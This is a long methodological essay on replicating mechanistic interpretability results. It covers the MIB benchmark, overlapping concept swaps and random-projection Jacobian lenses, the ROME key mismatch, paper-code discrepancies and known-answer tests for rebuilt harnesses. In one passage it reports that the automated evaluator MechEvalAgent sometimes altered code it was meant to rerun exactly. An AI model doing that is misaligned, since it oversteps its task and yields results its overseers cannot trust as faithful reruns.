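*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fixes many of these choices in advance. It covers four tasks: the John and Mary sentences, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It uses four open models with 117 million to 8 billion parameters, and a fifth model trained to contain a known circuit. One of its two tracks tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding where a model represents a particular variable.

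Every prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual prompt, which supplies the replacement activations. Two groups therefore can't get different results because one replaced "John" with the other name in the sentence and the other with a random name. The outcome measure is the logit difference, which Mueller and colleagues chose on Zhang and Nanda's recommendation, while acknowledging that no measure is perfect. They define faithfulness as

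f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A circuit with the same logit difference as the fully ablated network scores 0, and one that matches the full network scores 1.

Researchers had used faithfulness for two purposes, and MIB has a separate measure for each. On the first, a method scores higher if it finds components that improve the answer, so a circuit with f = 1.5 scores higher than one with f = 1. The second is the distance between f and 1, so f = 1.5 is as bad as f = 0.5. The second measure suits a researcher who wants to explain everything the model does, including the parts that hurt its performance.

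MIB also requires each method to produce circuits at ten fixed sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. The method's result is an area calculated from the ten scores. Mueller and colleagues count a component as all its outgoing connections, and a single neuron as the corresponding fraction of them, so that circuits made of different parts can be compared. The final evaluation uses private test data, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test.

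With these choices fixed, the best methods for finding circuits were attribution methods, which estimate each component's influence on the output, and methods that learn which components to mask. Sparse autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons at locating known variables, and *MIB* says this challenges other recent findings.

MIB is useful for repeating a circuit study, but it wouldn't settle the disputes over concept injection. Its tasks have short answers with a known correct token, and it compares methods rather than checking published claims. It doesn't standardise the strength of a steering vector, how long the vector is applied while the model writes an answer, or the instructions given to a judge model.

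### Swapping two concepts that overlap

The Jacobian lens studies depend on a swap whose description leaves room for error. Gurnee and colleagues put the two token vectors side by side in a matrix, V, and compute

c = V†h, then h → h + V(σ(c) − c)

V†, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the amounts of the two vectors that together come closest to the activation h. σ swaps the two amounts.

Suppose the vector for "spider" is a = (1, 0), the vector for "ant" is b = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is h = (3, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1 and their cosine is 0.6, so they overlap a good deal. The activation equals 2.4a + 1b. Swapping the coefficients gives 1a + 2.4b = (2.44, 1.92).

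A programmer could easily use dot products instead. A figure caption in the paper describes the swap as reading the activation's "projections" onto the two vectors, and the usual way to get the size of a projection onto a vector of length 1 is to take the dot product. Because the "ant" and "spider" vectors overlap, the dot products, 3 and 2.44, count part of h twice. Using them in place of c in the formula gives (2.776, 1.248).

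The first edit moves h by (−0.56, 1.12) and the second by (−0.224, 0.448), which is the same direction but only 0.4 times as far. For vectors of length 1, this factor is always 1 minus their cosine. The two versions therefore agree when the vectors are at right angles, but the dot-product version may barely change h when the vectors are similar, as those for two European countries might be.

The weaker swap can even leave the original concept with the larger dot product. After the correct swap, the activation's dot products with "spider" and "ant" are 2.44 and 3, the reverse of their original values. After the weaker one, they are 2.776 and 2.664, so the one with "spider" is still larger. This happens whenever the cosine between the two concept vectors is above 0.5. A replicator might conclude that the model doesn't use the concept when the real cause is that the harness never completed the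 swap. In the original experiments, too, more swaps succeeded at double strength.

Another sentence in the paper describes subtracting the projection onto one vector and adding an equal amount of the other. Following that description literally gives h − 3a + 3b = (1.8, 3.2), an edit more than twice as large as the formula's. The formula is the definition to use, and *Jacobian Lens Playground* also uses the pseudoinverse.

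The formula's output also depends on the lengths of the vectors. If b were twice as long, the amounts would be 2.4 and 0.5, and the swap would give (3.38, 3.84). Anyone replicating the result therefore has to know whether the original code scaled the vectors first.

If a harness applies the swap at several layers, the residual stream carries the first edit forward to the next layer. Measuring and exchanging the amounts again there will largely undo the edit, because swapping (2.44, 1.92) gives back (3, 0.8). Gurnee and colleagues call their swaps "clamped", which suggests that they held the new amounts fixed across the chosen layers.

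Ablating several overlapping vectors raises the same issue. In this two-dimensional example, removing the whole space spanned by a and b leaves (0, 0). Removing the projection onto a and then the projection of what remains onto b gives (−0.384, 0.288). Subtracting both original projections at once overshoots to (−1.464, −1.152), which pushes the model away from both concepts instead of just deleting them. The developer of *JLence* used the first method. Gurnee and colleagues describe setting the projection onto each of ten vectors to zero, which most naturally means the first method too, but a programmer could implement that description in any of the three ways.

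### Precision and random projections

A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, so rounding can matter when code subtracts two large values that are nearly equal. For some readouts, *JLence* estimated the effect of a small push by running the model with the push in each direction and subtracting the results. A smaller push is more accurate in theory, but on Gemma-2 9B the error rose from 0.5% with a push of 0.1 to 7% at 0.01 and 33% at 0.001, because the true difference became too small relative to the rounding error. A push of 0.01 had worked on the smaller models. For the same reason, *J-Lens* used 64-bit numbers to check the gradients when testing the lens on GPT-2.

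Some published lenses come from models running in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. The code for the *jacobian-lens* folder on Hugging Face uses bfloat16 and 100 passages. A lens for a small DeepSeek model, in *jspace-lenses*, uses bfloat16 and 40 passages, and its running average was still changing by about 5% at the end. That change could come from the low precision, the small number of passages, or both.

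Another collection with the same name, *jspace-lenses*, fits the lens with less computation. For Llama-3.1-8B, the developer replaced the usual 4,096 backward passes per passage with 32 random projections, 128 times fewer, and used 1,000 passages. The collection's file for Qwen2.5-7B has the same settings.

Each projection starts from a random vector z, for example one whose entries are all 1 or −1. One backward pass gives zᵀJ, a random mixture of all the rows of the Jacobian, J. The standard way to turn these mixtures back into a matrix is to multiply each by its z and average over the m projections:

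Ĵ = (1/m) Σ zₖ(zₖᵀJ)

This estimate is right on average because the unwanted combinations of rows have random signs and cancel out over many projections, but with few projections they don't cancel completely. For vectors of 1s and −1s, the typical size of the error relative to J is √((d − 1)/m), where d is the size of the residual stream and m is the number of projections. With d = 4,096 and m = 32, the error is about 11 times as large as J.

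The *jspace-lenses* documentation doesn't specify whether the code draws new random vectors for each passage or reuses the same 32, and this changes the error over 1,000 passages. If the vectors are new each time, there are 32,000 projections in total and the error falls to about 36%, or somewhat higher if the Jacobians vary a lot between passages. If they are reused, adding passages doesn't reduce this error, and the lens can only produce outputs in a 32-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space.

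Because the noise from a 36% error is spread over thousands of directions, it shifts the cosine between the converted activation and any one token's unembedding vector by only about 0.006. A token that scores well above the others keeps its rank, while tokens with similar scores change order. With reused vectors, the shift would be about 0.18. Llama has more than 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so at that noise level the highest-ranked tokens could all be there by chance.

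This noise adds to the sampling error from using a limited number of passages. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineering analysis of the method on GPT-2 medium, found that sampling error falls with the square root of the number of passages and is about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20. For Olmo, the similarity of 0.987 between two lenses implies a sampling error of roughly 11% with 25 passages, and so about 20% with eight. The full calculation on eight passages takes about as many backward passes as all 32,000 projections. The comparison is rough because it spans different models and layers, but it suggests that the full calculation on eight passages would have given a less noisy lens.

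## What should a replicator follow when the paper and its code disagree?

Sometimes a paper describes a step clearly, but the released code does something else. A replicator then has to decide whether to follow the text or the code, and it's possible that neither version tests the claim properly.

*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) sorts discrepancies between papers and their code into three types. In a difference, the code follows different logic from what the paper describes. In a paper omission, the paper leaves out an important step that the code contains, and in a code omission, the repository lacks a step that the paper describes. The causes are mostly mundane, such as having different people write the code and the paper, simplifying the text for readability, or updating the code without updating the manuscript. The 92 real cases in *SciCoQA* come from GitHub issues and published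 reproduction attempts, and 55% of them are differences. These cases can't show how common discrepancies are, because they include only those that somebody noticed and reported.

### The two keys in ROME

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is a method for changing a single fact in a language model. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to test their hypothesis that the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers store facts. Each block has two weight matrices. The first produces a key, k, which is a vector for the subject of a sentence, such as "Space Needle". The second, W, turns the key into a value, v, which contains the facts the model has stored about the subject. If the hypothesis is right, changing W so that it turns the same key into a different value should make the model output that the Space Needle is in Paris.

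The new matrix has to give the right value for k while disturbing other facts as little as possible. The solution is

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / [(C⁻¹k)ᵀk]

Here v is the new value, v − Wk is its difference from the current value, and C is a matrix estimated from keys in Wikipedia text. The denominator scales the change so that Ŵ maps k exactly to v. A subject's key depends on the words before the subject, so Meng and colleagues define k as the average of the subject's key over random short texts placed in front of it.

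Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the released code computed something else:

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / [(C⁻¹k)ᵀk₀]

In two of the four places where the equation has k, the code used k₀, the key from the original prompt without any random text in front. This is harmless for most facts, but it makes the denominator a product of two different keys, which can be close to zero even when both keys are large. The denominator in the paper's equation multiplies k by itself, which always gives a positive number.

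Suppose C is the identity matrix and k = (1, 0). If k₀ = (0.8, 0.6), the denominator is 0.8, and dividing by it makes the change 1.25 times as large. If k₀ = (0.02, 1), the denominator is 0.02, and dividing by it makes the change 50 times as large.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same mismatch and measured its effect. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 for ordinary edits and 0.04 for edits that broke the model. Perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text, was 69 before editing and reached 26,085 after a single bad edit. When they used the averaged key throughout, the highest perplexity for the same edits was 71.

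In nearly all the bad cases in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt. The first token has no earlier context, and its activations are unusual in these models. Adding random text before the subject moves it out of the first position, so k and k₀ end up far apart.

### What the correction changed

Gupta and colleagues used each version of the code to make 5,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Their r-ROME uses the averaged key throughout, as the paper describes, and p-ROME uses k₀ throughout. They first made each edit separately and then made all of them one after another on the same model.

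| Edits to GPT-J | Score (%) | Released code | r-ROME | p-ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | New fact preferred to the old one | 99.92 | 99.74 | 99.90 |
| Separate | Same, with a paraphrased prompt | 96.29 | 99.09 | 97.04 |
| Separate | Other facts unaffected | 75.80 | 80.62 | 80.00 |
| Separate | Overall | 89.32 | 92.22 | 91.42 |
| In succession | New fact preferred to the old one | 62.43 | 97.92 | 99.94 |
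| In succession | Same, with a paraphrased prompt | 59.12 | 96.23 | 94.05 |
| In succession | Other facts unaffected | 52.05 | 59.52 | 52.57 |
| In succession | Overall | 57.53 | 80.20 | 75.64 |

A fault that affects only a few facts barely changes the average over separate edits, but in a long sequence one bad edit is enough to ruin the model for all the edits after it. On GPT-2 XL, the overall score for separate edits was 89.35 before the correction and 89.18 after it, so the original finding that ROME can insert single facts still holds. Rerunning the released code would have confirmed that finding without revealing the mistake.

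Later work that used ROME needs more revision. Several groups, including Gupta's, had reported that a single ROME edit could destroy a model, which made ROME look unsuitable for repeated editing. Gupta and colleagues now attribute the sudden collapse to the implementation, although r-ROME still degrades a model gradually over many edits. Researchers had also used ROME to study unlearning and how models recall facts. Those results are worth checking again if they depend on edits to subjects at the start of a prompt.

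The error had also spread to EasyEdit, a shared model-editing toolkit. In a GitHub issue titled *Incorporating Corrected Implementation of ROME in EasyEdit*, Akshat Gupta asked the maintainers to add the corrected version. They agreed but postponed the work because of a conference deadline.

Yang and colleagues found that the corrected code mostly failed to insert the facts that had caused the collapse. On GPT-2 XL, it succeeded for only 5% of them, compared with more than 90% for ordinary facts. This makes it harder to conclude that the paper was right and the code was wrong.

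This happens because the paper's Ŵ maps k to v, while the code's Ŵ maps k₀ to v. The test prompts have no random text in front, so they produce k₀. When k and k₀ are far apart, the corrected version stores the fact under a key that the test prompt never produces. When Yang and colleagues put random text in front of the test prompts as well, success on GPT-2 XL rose to 100%, but success on paraphrases rose only to 17%.

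For these facts, the released code breaks the model, and the paper's equation leaves the model intact but usually fails to add the new fact, so neither does what ROME is supposed to do. These results are also relevant to the original hypothesis, because they show that a subject at the start of a text can have a very different key from the same subject later on.

### Repairing code that doesn't run

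ROME's released code ran, but many of the scripts for *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu et al., 2024) needed substantial changes before they would work. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found this when they repeated the study in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. They also found the code spread over several branches of the repository. The original study examined what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model knows. For example, given "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", the model can continue with "Apple" from memory or copy "Google" from the prompt.

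They merged the branches, rewrote the R plotting scripts in Python, and fixed coding errors that had caused mismatches with the published results. These repairs were probably necessary, but they introduce a bias, because people look for bugs when a result differs from the paper and have little reason to when it matches.

The data didn't match the description either. Ortu and colleagues said they kept only prompts for which the model gave the correct answer when nothing contradicted it. Dotsinski and colleagues found that this was true of 9,137 of the 10,000 prompts for Pythia 6.9B, but only 5,179 of the 10,000 for GPT-2 small. They followed the text, pooling the two sets and filtering them again for each model, which kept the new prompts close to the originals.

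With these changes, most of the claims held on both original models. Attention contributed more than the feed-forward blocks to the choice between the two answers, and a few attention heads had a large influence on it. The heads that favoured the fact worked mainly by suppressing the copied word. The claim that factual information appears at the subject's position held for GPT-2 small but not for Pythia, and Dotsinski and colleagues point out that the original paper's own results for Pythia don't support it either.

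Llama 3.1 8B also showed competition between the two answers, but its heads were much less specialised. On GPT-2 small, multiplying two heads' attention to the false answer by 5 raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46%. On Llama, neither strengthening the two most helpful heads in this way nor switching off the head that most favoured copying had much effect, with the share rising from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues can't tell whether Llama uses more heads for this or whether the logit lens, which they used to find the heads, misses the important ones.

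The paper uses "ablation" to mean multiplying by 5, but the word normally means removing something. A programmer who worked only from that word would probably multiply by zero.

They also found a problem with the GPT-2 prompts that neither the paper's description nor a correct rerun would have revealed. More than half were about vehicles or electronics, and these typically asked who made a product whose name begins with the maker, such as "Honda Aviator". The subject already contained the answer, which may be why the subject's position looked so important. In most other subject areas, strengthening the same two heads still left the copied answer ahead.

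### What automated checks can find

Checking a repository by hand takes hours, so researchers have started to automate it. Bai and colleagues tested their automated evaluator, MechEvalAgent, on 20 agent-written projects and ten human-written repositories, including ROME's. Ten of the agent-written projects repeated known results, such as the John and Mary circuit, and the other ten explored open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm.

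MechEvalAgent works through yes-or-no checklists in three areas:

- **Coherence:** whether the conclusions match the results and the code follows the plan.
- **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs, and whether a new agent that hasn't seen the report gets results within 5% of the original.
- **Generalisability:** whether the finding or method carries over to a new model, new data or a similar task.

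80% of the projects failed at least one coherence check. In 23.3%, the code didn't follow the plan. All 20 agent-written projects lacked adequate measures of uncertainty or statistical significance, as did four of the ten human-written ones.

The reproducibility failure rate of over 90% sounds worse than it is. A project failed a check if it failed in any of three runs. One of the checks was for duplicated code, which doesn't prevent anyone from reproducing a result, and human judges agreed with MechEvalAgent on this check in only 30–40% of projects.

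An agent wrote the project with correlations of 0.66 and 0.72, which studied how a model completes acronyms and whose code used only the first 20 examples. The human judges missed the discrepancy, but MechEvalAgent flagged it in all three runs. The repository without the probe-training and attack scripts was written by humans, and the human judges noticed that gap too. A replicator has only the text to follow for those experiments.

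MechEvalAgent agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time when it could run the code, but about 45% of the time on average when it could only read the code or the report. However, it sometimes altered code that it was supposed to rerun exactly, which creates another version that matches neither the paper nor the repository.

AI systems that only read the paper and code miss many discrepancies. The best models that Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested found 46.7% of the real cases and had particular trouble with details that the paper left out. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dude*, attribute this partly to models typically starting from a statement in the paper and looking for the matching code, so they never come across a step that only the code contains.

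Searching in both directions with several agents raised the share of discrepancies found from 58.7% to 75.0%, but precision fell from 91.5% to 74.2% because the agents reported trivial details. Liu and colleagues therefore added filters to remove code that has little bearing on the paper's contribution. For example, code that stores a model's numbers in eight bits matters in a paper about compression but hardly matters in one about a new attention design. In interpretability, filters like these could remove code that does matter, because storing numbers at low precision may distort the activations under study even if the paper is about something else.

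### Does releasing code help?

Raff and Farris (2022), in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, argue that releasing code can make a field's results less reliable. Released code lets everyone use a method without checking that it matches the paper's description, so a mistake spreads along with the method. Without the code, the method spreads only if other people succeed in implementing it from the paper. Authors who release code also have less reason to explain the method properly, because they can leave awkward details to the code.

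Raff and Farris's main example is word2vec, a widely used method for turning words into vectors. Researchers studied it for six years, using the original code or direct translations of it, before anyone publicly documented that the code did not follow the steps described in the paper. Raff and Farris suggest that the field would have been better off if the code had never been released, because failed attempts to reproduce the method would have forced its authors to correct the description. They present this as an opinion, admit that they don't know how to test it properly, and stress that they are not against open code.

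ROME partly supports them, because groups that reused its code inherited the second key, while anyone who implemented the published equation correctly would have avoided the collapse. But Gupta and colleagues found the cause by reading the code, after studying the mathematics at length and finding no reason for such large updates. If Meng and colleagues had kept the code private, researchers with stable results could not have explained why the original version broke.

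*Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* (2017) made this argument in general terms. Researchers who write new code may avoid an error in the original, but they need both the article and the original code to find out why the two versions disagree. With only the article, they often can't explain a failure, so they tend to report only their successes.

The code may also be the only complete record of what the authors did, as it was for the 20-example limit in the acronym project. Raff and Farris reply that code is harder to understand than good prose and can't replace a proper explanation. That is true and a good reason to write better papers, but it doesn't show that hiding the code would improve them.

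Independent implementations aren't automatically correct either. Raff and Farris cite older studies of scientific software in which separate implementations of the same algorithm, given identical inputs, agreed to only one significant figure. Disagreement that large shows that at least one program is wrong, but not which one. Knowing that released code runs doesn't help much. *Sustainable computational science* (2017) points out that a well-known survey of research software tested whether the code would build, but not whether it did what the papers described.

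On balance, the arguments for releasing code are stronger. The harm that Raff and Farris describe comes from assuming that code is correct because it is available. Replicators can avoid this by writing the disputed part themselves before they look at the original code.

### Running both versions

A replicator should follow the code to check a published number and the text to test the paper's explanation. If both versions are available, running both on the same inputs is better. ROME provides examples of three of the four possible outcomes.

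| Which version gives the result? | What this suggests | Example from ROME |
|---|---|---|
| Both | The discrepancy doesn't matter for this result | Inserting most single facts |
| Only the code | The result depends on something the paper doesn't describe | Sudden collapse after one edit |
| Only the text | A fault in the code was hiding the effect | Thousands of edits without sudden collapse |
| Neither | The cause may be the data, the software versions or the original report | None |

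The answer can differ between results from the same paper, so a successful comparison for one result doesn't settle the others. Changing one thing at a time also helps. Gupta and colleagues' p-ROME avoids the collapse without using the averaged key, which shows that mixing keys caused the collapse and that averaging was not essential. The equivalent test for the acronym project would be to rerun the original code with only the 20-example limit removed. If that gives 0.72, the limit accounts for the whole difference.

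The paper's claim can still be wrong if both versions agree. For example, two harnesses that use the same vehicle and electronics prompts would both make the subject's position look important. The comparison also requires the original code, which outsiders don't have for Lindsey's experiment on Claude. If two rebuilds of concept injection differ in a detail, nobody outside Anthropic can check which one matches what Lindsey ran.

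## How can a rewritten harness be shown to work?

When two rebuilds disagree and nobody outside the original laboratory can see the original code, researchers may be inclined to trust the one that finds the effect. The sociologist Harry Collins called this problem the experimenter's regress in *Changing Order* (1985). One of his main cases was the search for gravitational waves. Around 1970, the physicist Joseph Weber reported that large aluminium bars in his laboratory were detecting the waves. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. Physicists wanted to judge those detectors by whether they could detect gravitational waves, but they disagreed about whether any waves were strong enough to detect.

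If a replicator uses a rewritten harness to inject "bread" into Llama and the model reports nothing, the code may be at fault. But if the replicator accepts that the code works only when the model reports bread, every failure will be blamed on a bug and none can count against the published claim. Bugs can also go unnoticed when the model does report bread, because people rarely look for them in code that gave the expected answer.

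### Testing an instrument on something else

Allan Franklin replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that experimenters can calibrate an instrument on a signal they already understand. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and checked that the pulses showed up in the data. Weber preferred a different method of analysis, which was worse at finding the pulses, and argued that real waves might not look like them. The critics then tried his method and still found no waves.

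A test with a known answer can also use data that contains no effect. Weber reported simultaneous signals in his own data and another group's, but because of a mix-up over time zones, the two recordings were about four hours apart. Since his method found coincidences in those recordings, it could find them in any pair of recordings, whether or not they shared a real signal.

Collins replied to Franklin that calibration assumes the artificial signal is enough like the real one. This is a fair objection, because a calibration is weak evidence about a disputed case that doesn't resemble the known one. Software has an advantage here, since the correct output for some inputs follows from the mathematics. Checking the code on such an input is called a known-answer test. Replicators can choose from several such tests, but the easiest ones to pass provide the least evidence that the harness works.

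### Edits with a known result

The simplest test is to run the intervention code at a strength of zero. Adding 0 × v to an activation doesn't change it, so the logits should be identical with and without the harness attached. If they differ, the harness is changing something it shouldn't, such as numerical precision.

*JLence* computes the Jacobian by adding a vector of zeros (a zero edit) at every layer and calculating how the output would change if those vectors changed. One of its checks, similar to the zero-edit test, applies the readout to the model's final activation and compares the result with the model's own logits. The largest difference was 0.0 on all four models.

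Comparing the model's logits can reveal mistakes that comparing only its top tokens would miss. Gemma-2, for example, limits its logits by replacing each one, x, with 30 × tanh(x/30), which turns logits of 30 and 20 into about 22.8 and 17.5. A rewritten harness that left this out would still rank the tokens correctly, but it would make the first token about 22,000 times as likely as the second, instead of about 214 times. Anthropic's *jacobian-lens* code returns the model's logits along with the lens's, so the comparison is easy to make.

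A harness will pass a zero-edit test even if it never edits anything or edits the wrong layer. The faulty concept swap that uses dot products also passes, because when the two amounts are not swapped, it adds zero, as the correct version does.

A replicator therefore also needs to test edits with predictable effects. A swap should exchange the amounts of the two concept vectors and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the activation contained 2.4 of "spider" and 1 of "ant". The correct swap leaves 1 and 2.4, while the dot-product version leaves 1.84 and 1.56, so measuring the amounts again would reveal the error. An edit at one token should also leave the logits at all earlier tokens unchanged, because information doesn't flow from later tokens to earlier ones. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports this kind of check on the gradients,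 which found no influence of later tokens on earlier ones.

The four checks in *JLence* cover the readout and the Jacobian but not the swap or the ablation, which two of its six findings depend on. The swap had a control, the question about Germany, but when it failed, nothing showed whether the model or the swap code was responsible.

### What the identity and gradient tests cover

If Jₗ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens must give the same output as the logit lens. *JLence* and the GPT-2 repetition both ran this test and got a difference of exactly 0.0. This shows that the code around the matrix works, but it doesn't test the original Jₗ, which the identity matrix has replaced. A program that mistakenly swaps the rows and columns of Jₗ would still pass, because swapping them leaves the identity matrix unchanged.

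Another test runs the real calculation on a case where the answer is known. If the code measures how the target layer responds to a nudge at that same layer, each number should affect only itself, at its own position, so the result should be the identity matrix times a constant. The constant depends on how the program averages over positions. For example, a passage of 128 tokens has 8,256 ways to pair a position with itself or a later one, and the nudge has an effect in only 128 of them.

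| How the program combines positions | Constant for 128 tokens |
|---|---|
| Averages over all pairs | 2/129, or about 0.016 |
| Averages over the affected positions, then over the nudged ones | About 0.042 |
| Adds up the affected positions, then averages over the nudged ones | 1 |

The output of *JLence* exactly matches its expected result, which is the first answer. The third answer is the expected result for the Olmo code, and the output matches it. *jacobian-lens* also documents the third method. The ambiguity comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, whose equation averages over later positions, while the pseudocode in its appendix sums over them.

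Each program passes its own test, but the two compute different matrices. When all the passages are the same length, the first and third methods differ only by a factor of 64.5. The rescaling step before unembedding removes this factor from the readout, and the factor also cancels out in a swap, but it does affect steering. If two people add the "spider" vector at strength 4, one using each method, one of them adds a vector 64.5 times as long as the other's. *JLence* has a function that scales its vectors to length 1, which avoids the problem. The second method differs from these two by more than a constant factor, because it gives more weight to positions near the end of the passage.

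A finite-difference test checks the matrix. The code pushes an activation a small distance ε in some direction u, pushes it the same distance the other way, and divides the difference between the two outputs by 2ε. The result should be close to Jₗu. In the GPT-2 repetition, which used 64-bit numbers, the largest relative error was 8.4 × 10⁻⁷. *JLence* used 32-bit numbers and got errors between 0.5% and 2.1%. At that precision, the test can catch a matrix with its rows and columns exchanged, but could miss an error that changed the matrix by 1%. The test also ruled out a known fault on Apple's graphics hardware, in which the software silently returns a Jacobian full of zeros.

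On Gemma-2 9B, *JLence* passed this test only after its developer made the push ten times larger, which cut the error from 7% to 0.49%. The error grew as the push shrank, as expected from rounding, whereas a wrong matrix would have stayed wrong at every size. Adjusting a test until the code passes looks a lot like the regress, but this pattern is evidence that rounding caused the larger error. Reporting the errors at several sizes, as the README does, is therefore more convincing than reporting only the one that passed.

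The finite-difference test also can't detect when the program has the wrong location for a layer, because the test uses that same location. The early Olmo code, which captured each layer's input instead of its output, would have changed the activation in the wrong place as well, and the two answers would have agreed. Nor does the test check whether the text used for fitting was suitable, or anything that happens after the readout, including the outcome measure.

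### Matching a published lens

The developer of the Olmo lenses found all four mistakes by fitting a lens to another model, Qwen3.5-4B, for which a lens already existed. Besides the layer mix-up, there were three conventions to get right:

- The published lens measures effects on the second-to-last layer.
- It leaves out the first four tokens and the last token of each passage.
- It averages within each passage before averaging across passages, so that long passages don't count for more.

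With these in place, the new lens matched the published one with a cosine similarity of 0.9984 across 12 concept tokens, and the vectors had almost the same lengths. The developer could then use the same code on Olmo, which had no lens to compare against. This is close to what Franklin had in mind, because the known case and the new one differ only in the model.

It is easy to miss that the method uses the second-to-last layer. The paper's main equation uses the final layer, and only the appendix explains that the default lens stops one layer earlier. *JLence*, which rebuilt the method from a blog post, uses the final layer. Its checks could not have revealed the discrepancy, because they test whether the code does what its developer intended. The discrepancy may not matter much in practice, since Gurnee and colleagues saw only a small improvement from stopping early, although they noticed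 that the last layer sometimes added noise to the readout.

A high similarity between two lenses can also mislead. The residual stream carries most of an activation forward unchanged, so every Jacobian contains a large piece of the identity matrix. The Olmo notes report that a lens for a model with random weights had a similarity of 0.509 to the lens for the fully trained model. After the developer subtracted the part that passes through unchanged, the similarity fell to 0.008. Any comparison of two lenses should therefore start with this subtraction.

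A rebuild that matches a published lens also reproduces any mistakes in that lens. Lenses that came from the original code, such as those in the *jacobian-lens* folder on Hugging Face, are safer to use. Even then, matching them tests only the readout. Authors could extend the test to interventions by publishing a few activations from an open model before and after an edit, which would take very little space.

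### Finding the effect where it is supposed to be

The strongest test of a whole harness is to run it on the original model with the original prompts and see whether the published effect appears. This checks the prompts, the edit, the positions and the scoring together. Dotsinski and colleagues did this on GPT-2 small and Pythia when they repeated the study of competing mechanisms. They then found that strengthening two attention heads had little effect on Llama, and the earlier test made a fault in the shared code a less likely explanation.

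Recovering the published effect doesn't prove that a rewritten harness works, because the harness may repeat a mistake from the original experiment. If the harness fails to find the effect, the original result or the new code could be wrong. Someone who doubts the original effect also won't accept it as a known answer to test against.

Outsiders can't run the test on Claude, so the best substitute is an open model on which someone else has already found the effect. The null result for concept injection on Llama-3.1-405B lacked this check, because the researcher tested only that model and never saw a successful detection. The harness could evidently inject something, but nothing showed that it would have recorded a detection if one had occurred. Macar and colleagues have published code and detection rates for Gemma3-27B, so a researcher could first check whether a new harness roughly reproduces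 those rates. If it did, finding zero detections on Llama with the same harness would be much harder to dismiss.

Results from a single model can give some evidence that a harness works. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda and colleagues clearly succeeded on Qwen with multilingual prompts and typing errors, using the same lens that failed on poetry and arithmetic. A badly fitted lens would probably have failed on all four. If experimenter error caused the failures, it is more likely in the questions or scoring for poetry and arithmetic. This reasoning would be stronger if the group had named the calibration tasks in advance, because otherwise a researcher can treat whichever tasks work as the calibration and set aside the ones that fail.

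### Random directions

A random-direction control replaces the concept vector with a random vector of the same length. If the effect remains, it doesn't depend on the concept. The control tests the interpretation of an experiment more than its code, so a correct harness can still fail it.

Gurnee and colleagues use random directions to estimate how many token vectors are active at once. They rebuild an activation from more and more token vectors and stop when the next one helps less than a random direction would. They typically found about 25. In *JLence*, a control of this kind provided the evidence against selectivity.

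A random direction may be easy to beat as a control, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it is nearly at right angles to almost everything the model uses. Drawing random directions from inside the region under study gives a stricter comparison. In the Llama-3.3-70B experiment, random directions from the supposed workspace produced a higher probability of "yes" than real concepts did, so the experimenter stopped using the count of "yes" answers as the outcome measure. The mathematical checks on the lens could not have shown that this measure had failed.

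### Does 6.1% match 6–7%?

The same experiment includes a careful calibration of the natural language autoencoder, as well as another calibration that doesn't work. In the careful one, the experimenter injected 24 known concepts, and the autoencoder identified all of them and none in random vectors. When the injection was weak enough that the concept made up only a small part of the activation, the autoencoder identified it in 46% of runs with the injection and in none without it.

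These are proper known-answer tests, since the experimenter knew what was injected. Collins's objection still applies, because the autoencoder learned from natural activations and the injected ones were artificial. In a preliminary trial on natural activations, the autoencoder never gave the exact number of characters in a line, although the Jacobian lens does show that number.

The workspace boundary got a much weaker check, the match between its 6.1% share of the variance and the paper's 6–7%. The two figures measure different things:

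| | Gurnee and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as inside | 16 token vectors, in positive amounts | The 200 strongest directions of the Jacobian |
| Chosen separately for each concept? | Yes | No |
| Layers | All workspace layers | Layer 53 |
| Share of variance | 6–7% (median) | 6.1% |

The Llama share also rises with the number of directions, reaching 50% with 1,076 and 90% with 4,450. The figures have different chance levels as well. If Llama's roughly 128,000 token vectors were random, the best 16 for a given concept would account for about 3% of the variance because there are so many to choose from, while 200 random directions would account for 2.4%.

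Measuring the same quantity in Llama would not have shown whether the rebuild was correct either, because the 6–7% was measured in Claude and nobody knew in advance what the share should be in Llama. The share varies even within Claude. For vectors representing the unspoken middle step of a question, Gurnee and colleagues report that 25 token vectors held roughly 10–15%. A result of 6% in Llama could therefore have come from a faulty rebuild, and 15% from a correct one.

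So the experimenter accepted the boundary because it produced the expected number, which is the regress again. The lens is probably fine, since it came from Anthropic's released fitting code, but the method for splitting the vectors was new and needed checking. Splitting the same concept vectors with the paper's method would have shown how far the two divisions agree.

### What does agreement between two programs prove?

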